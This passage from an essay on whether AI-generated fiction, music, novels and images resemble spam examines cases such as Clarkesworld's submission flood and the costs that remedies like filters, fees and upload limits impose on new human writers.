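3. Suspicious stories go into a separate queue that only Clarke reads.
4. If he is certain that a story breaks the rules, he bans the author. If he is only 99 percent sure, he rejects the story and flags the author for closer checks in future.
5. If he thinks the check made a mistake, he returns the story to the main queue. The magazine has published some of these stories.

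Clarke says his sorting system has got the magazine through much worse surges than the one that closed it. Authors whose stories it wrongly flags wait between a few hours and two weeks longer for an answer. The system means a lot of extra work for Clarke, which he has accepted because he wants new and little-known writers to have a way in. Schneier on Security's *AI-Generated Text Is Overwhelming Institutions* cautions that nobody knows how long the system will keep working.

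The early flood at Clarkesworld is as close to spam as generated fiction gets. The magazine invites stories but refuses any that involve AI, and authors must declare that theirs don't. Some people tell Clarke he should judge generated stories on their merits. He replies that they fall far below the magazine's standards, and that it has said it doesn't want them. It doesn't publish romance either, and romance writers don't insist that he read their work. His second reason is about consent, like Spamhaus's definition of spam, and would still apply if the stories were excellent.

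In 2025 the magazine received about 130 more submissions a month than the year before, not counting those that led to bans. Stories that Clarke suspected of involving AI, but not confidently enough to issue a ban, rose by about the same number, so they account for roughly all of the growth. More of these suspicious stories are now only partly generated, the United States has become their main source, and none of them reached the second round.

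Other magazines have published work that they later judged to be AI-generated. In March 2026, Solarpunk Magazine published two stories under different names in the same issue. Its editors later concluded that one person had submitted both and had used AI to write them, partly because the writer wouldn't discuss the craft of the stories or share early drafts (*We Unknowingly Published AI Slop and We're Taking Accountability*). Translunar Travelers Lounge had published a story by the same writer in February and removed it in July (*TTL's Statement on AI Generated Stories*, 2026). On December 3, 2026, The Martello Journal apologized in *We Got Hosed* for publishing work that its editors are "very confident" was AI-generated, though the contributor denies it.

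Unlike the three scientists of 2023, the editors who received these stories wanted them. They chose the stories from a pile of human work and changed their minds only when they began to doubt who had written them. If the editors are right, the stories were more like forgeries than spam.

Forgeries also harm editors' trust and morale. In Apex Magazine's *Reality, Exhaustion, and AI*, the editor Lesley Conner writes that after coming to believe her magazine had published a generated story, she felt she had to treat every author as a suspect. For the first time in 15 years as an editor, she seriously questioned whether the work was worth it.

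### Four other cases

"Fraud" describes Michael Smith's generated songs better than "spam" does. He made them for bots to play, so they had no willing listeners. Each song cost very little, and they took royalties from real musicians. But they didn't waste people's time, because hardly anyone came across them. The streaming services and the organizations that distribute royalties had to find them.

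The bestselling novel with substantial AI text in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study sold 80,431 copies in its first year. It didn't disclose the AI text, but its buyers chose to pay for the book, unlike people who receive spam. It also may not have been cheap to make, since someone could have spent months writing and revising the parts that weren't generated.

Buyers of labelled stock images knew which ones were generated, and nobody had to accept those. The flood of generated images probably did make good human images somewhat harder to find, which is a spam-like harm.

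The spam comparison fails when someone generates a picture for her own Christmas card, because she asked for it and looks at it herself, so nobody else has to sort anything. The comparison might start to hold if she sent 40 versions to a family group chat, because her relatives would have to sort through pictures they didn't ask for.

| Feature of spam | Stories sent to Clarkesworld in 2023 | Songs made for bots | Bestselling novel with undisclosed AI text | Labelled stock images | Picture for oneself |
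|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more costs almost nothing | Yes | Yes | Unknown | Yes | Yes |
| Others bear the cost of sorting | Yes, the editors | Partly, through fraud checks | Very little | Partly | No |
| Receivers haven't agreed | Yes | Yes, services forbid it | No | No | No |
| Almost nobody wants it | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| It deceives someone | Yes | Yes | Yes, by omission | No | No |
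| It harms genuine makers | Yes, by delaying or blocking them | Yes, by taking royalties | Probably, by taking sales | Yes, by taking sales | Rarely |

How closely generated content resembles spam is a poor predictor of how much human creators lose. The best evidence of a large loss of sales is for the labelled images, which have few of spam's features. The stories sent to Clarkesworld have all of those features, but human writers there mainly lost time and couldn't submit for a few weeks.

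### When readers want the generated novel

The main objection to the comparison is that spam harms people mainly through congestion, whereas a generated novel can also take a sale from our novelist because a reader prefers it to hers.

A perfect email filter would make spam harmless because nobody would see it, but perfect search in a bookshop wouldn't protect human authors. They might even lose more sales than they do now, since readers would find every generated novel they would enjoy.

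The two harms can also move in opposite directions as the tools improve, because better generated work is less like spam but competes more strongly with human work. Suppose 100 readers want a new romance. If the generated novels are bad, perhaps 15 readers give up looking and watch television, while two find a generated romance they like, so human authors lose 17 readers. If the generated novels become good, perhaps nobody gives up, but 40 readers choose one. Human authors then lose those 40 readers, although everybody found a book they wanted.

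Reimers and Waldfogel's evidence of a shrinking popularity gap and Chakrabarty and colleagues' evidence of a growing share of sales suggest a shift in this direction. If this continued, junk filters would help human novelists less and less.

Critics can reply that readers don't really choose generated novels, because they don't know what they are choosing and the shop's ranking determines what they see. If a tenth of the people who bought the novel that sold 80,431 copies would have refused it had they known about the AI text, then about 8,000 sales, worth around $64,000, depended on not disclosing it. A reader who wanted a human author and didn't get one has a fair complaint, even if she enjoyed the book.

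Nobody knows the true share, and Abel and Johnson's experiment can't measure it because their readers had already started the story. Labels didn't ruin sales of stock images, but they may matter more for a memoir, or for a book of advice whose readers assume that an expert wrote it. Willison describes a cookbook for people with fatty liver disease that looks generated. It is in the catalogue of Hoopla, which charges American libraries when a member borrows an e-book. A borrower can't easily tell whether the diet is sound, so borrowing the book is weak evidence that she'd want it if she knew how it was made.

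The complaint about ranking is harder to assess. If Coral Hart is right that Amazon's algorithm favours authors who publish every month, readers pick from a list that leaves out many slower writers, so their choices don't show whether they would have preferred our novelist's book. But a team of human ghostwriters would gain from the same rule, so the fault lies in the ranking rather than in AI.

These replies show only that some of the demand for generated novels depends on readers not knowing what they're buying or on the shop's choices. If the shop labelled every book honestly and stopped rewarding frequent publication, some readers would still choose generated romances. Our novelist might also make the serious objection that AI companies trained their models on her books without asking, but that has nothing to do with spam.

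### What spam remedies would cost new writers

Several magazines and publishers responded to the flood by closing to submissions. Wildhouse Publishing describes a run of indefinite closures after 2023 and a shift towards contacts that editors already trusted. Like a list of approved senders for email, this stops nearly all junk but also keeps out writers whom no editor knows. Clarke had worried in 2023 that such barriers would burden new and international authors. He mentioned regional bans as a possibility, because the early generated stories came mostly from outside the United States. By 2025 a ban on foreign submissions would have shut out writers in 132 countries and missed the largest source of slop.

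Opening to submissions only for short periods is gentler and lets editors plan their reading, but it doesn't necessarily reduce how much they have to read. Uncanny Magazine received 2,800 stories in two weeks, according to the magazine's *The Uncanny Valley*. That is nearly 200 a day, compared with about 41 a day at Clarkesworld. A writer who finishes her story a week late may also have to wait months for the next window.

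Magazines disagree about how to check stories for AI writing. Solarpunk Magazine and Translunar Travelers Lounge both refuse to use AI detectors. Their editors say detectors are more likely to wrongly flag people writing in a second language, among others. Detectors may also be getting easier to beat. A new company claims that its writing model scores as fully human on the detector Pangram, according to Author Media's *For Week Ending August 21, 2026* (2026). Asking for early drafts doesn't work for every writer either. In a reply to Solarpunk's statement, one writer said they plot and polish while writing, so they have no notes or drafts to show. Apex has decided not to ask for drafts, according to Apex Book Company's *AI Statement*.

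The poetry guidelines of Strange Horizons, another science fiction magazine, ask authors not to send chatbot work, but the editor Romie Stott doesn't want to read submissions with suspicion. Stott would rather let some cheats through than block people who belong in the magazine. This approach doesn't directly harm honest newcomers, though a cheat may take a place that one of them would have had. It also doesn't reduce the number of submissions, so it suits a magazine only while its editors can keep up.

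Clarke's combination of a filter and a human reader seems the best compromise for a magazine, but it would be harder for a shop. If Amazon spent three minutes on each of 300,000 new e-books a month, it would need about 94 full-time reviewers. It could afford them, but three minutes might be far too short to work out who wrote a competent book, even if it's long enough to spot an obviously broken one.

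Amazon's limit of three titles a day resembles the limits email providers place on new senders. But about 3,300 accounts uploading at that rate could supply all 300,000 of the month's new e-books. A limit of one title a month would be far stricter and wouldn't affect our novelist, but an author reissuing 20 out-of-print novels would need 20 months. Amazon would also have to check identities, or people would open more accounts. Even then, the limit would miss sellers who earn a lot from a few generated titles.

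Entry fees would deter hopeless submissions better than popular ones. Suppose a magazine charges $3 to consider a story that would earn $480. If a generated story has a one in 10,000 chance, the attempt is worth about five cents, so a sender who understands the odds won't bother. But a new human writer with a one in 150 chance would spend an average of $450 on fees for each story she sold. A $3 deposit, which the editor keeps only when certain that the author cheated, would be much fairer to her. But paying across borders can still be difficult in some countries, and India and Nigeria are among the ten countries that send Clarkesworld the most stories.

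In a bookshop, fees would mostly drive out books that few people buy, not the generated novels that compete most with our novelist's.

Ranking filters leave every book on sale but control which ones shoppers see. Deezer does the same with music by keeping generated songs out of its recommendations. A shop that couldn't reliably identify generated books might treat all unknown authors with caution, as email providers treat new senders. It could show each new title to a few shoppers and promote it only if some of them bought it.

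The flood makes such a trial less fair. Suppose the shop sets aside 10 million showings a month for new titles, and one shopper in 100 would buy a certain first novel. With 100,000 new titles a month, each gets 100 showings, and the novel has a 37 percent chance of selling no copies in its trial. With 300,000 titles, each gets about 33 showings, and the chance rises to 72 percent. The shop then usually couldn't tell a good first novel from one that nobody wants. Our novelist can get her first sales by emailing her mailing list, but someone publishing her first book doesn't have one.
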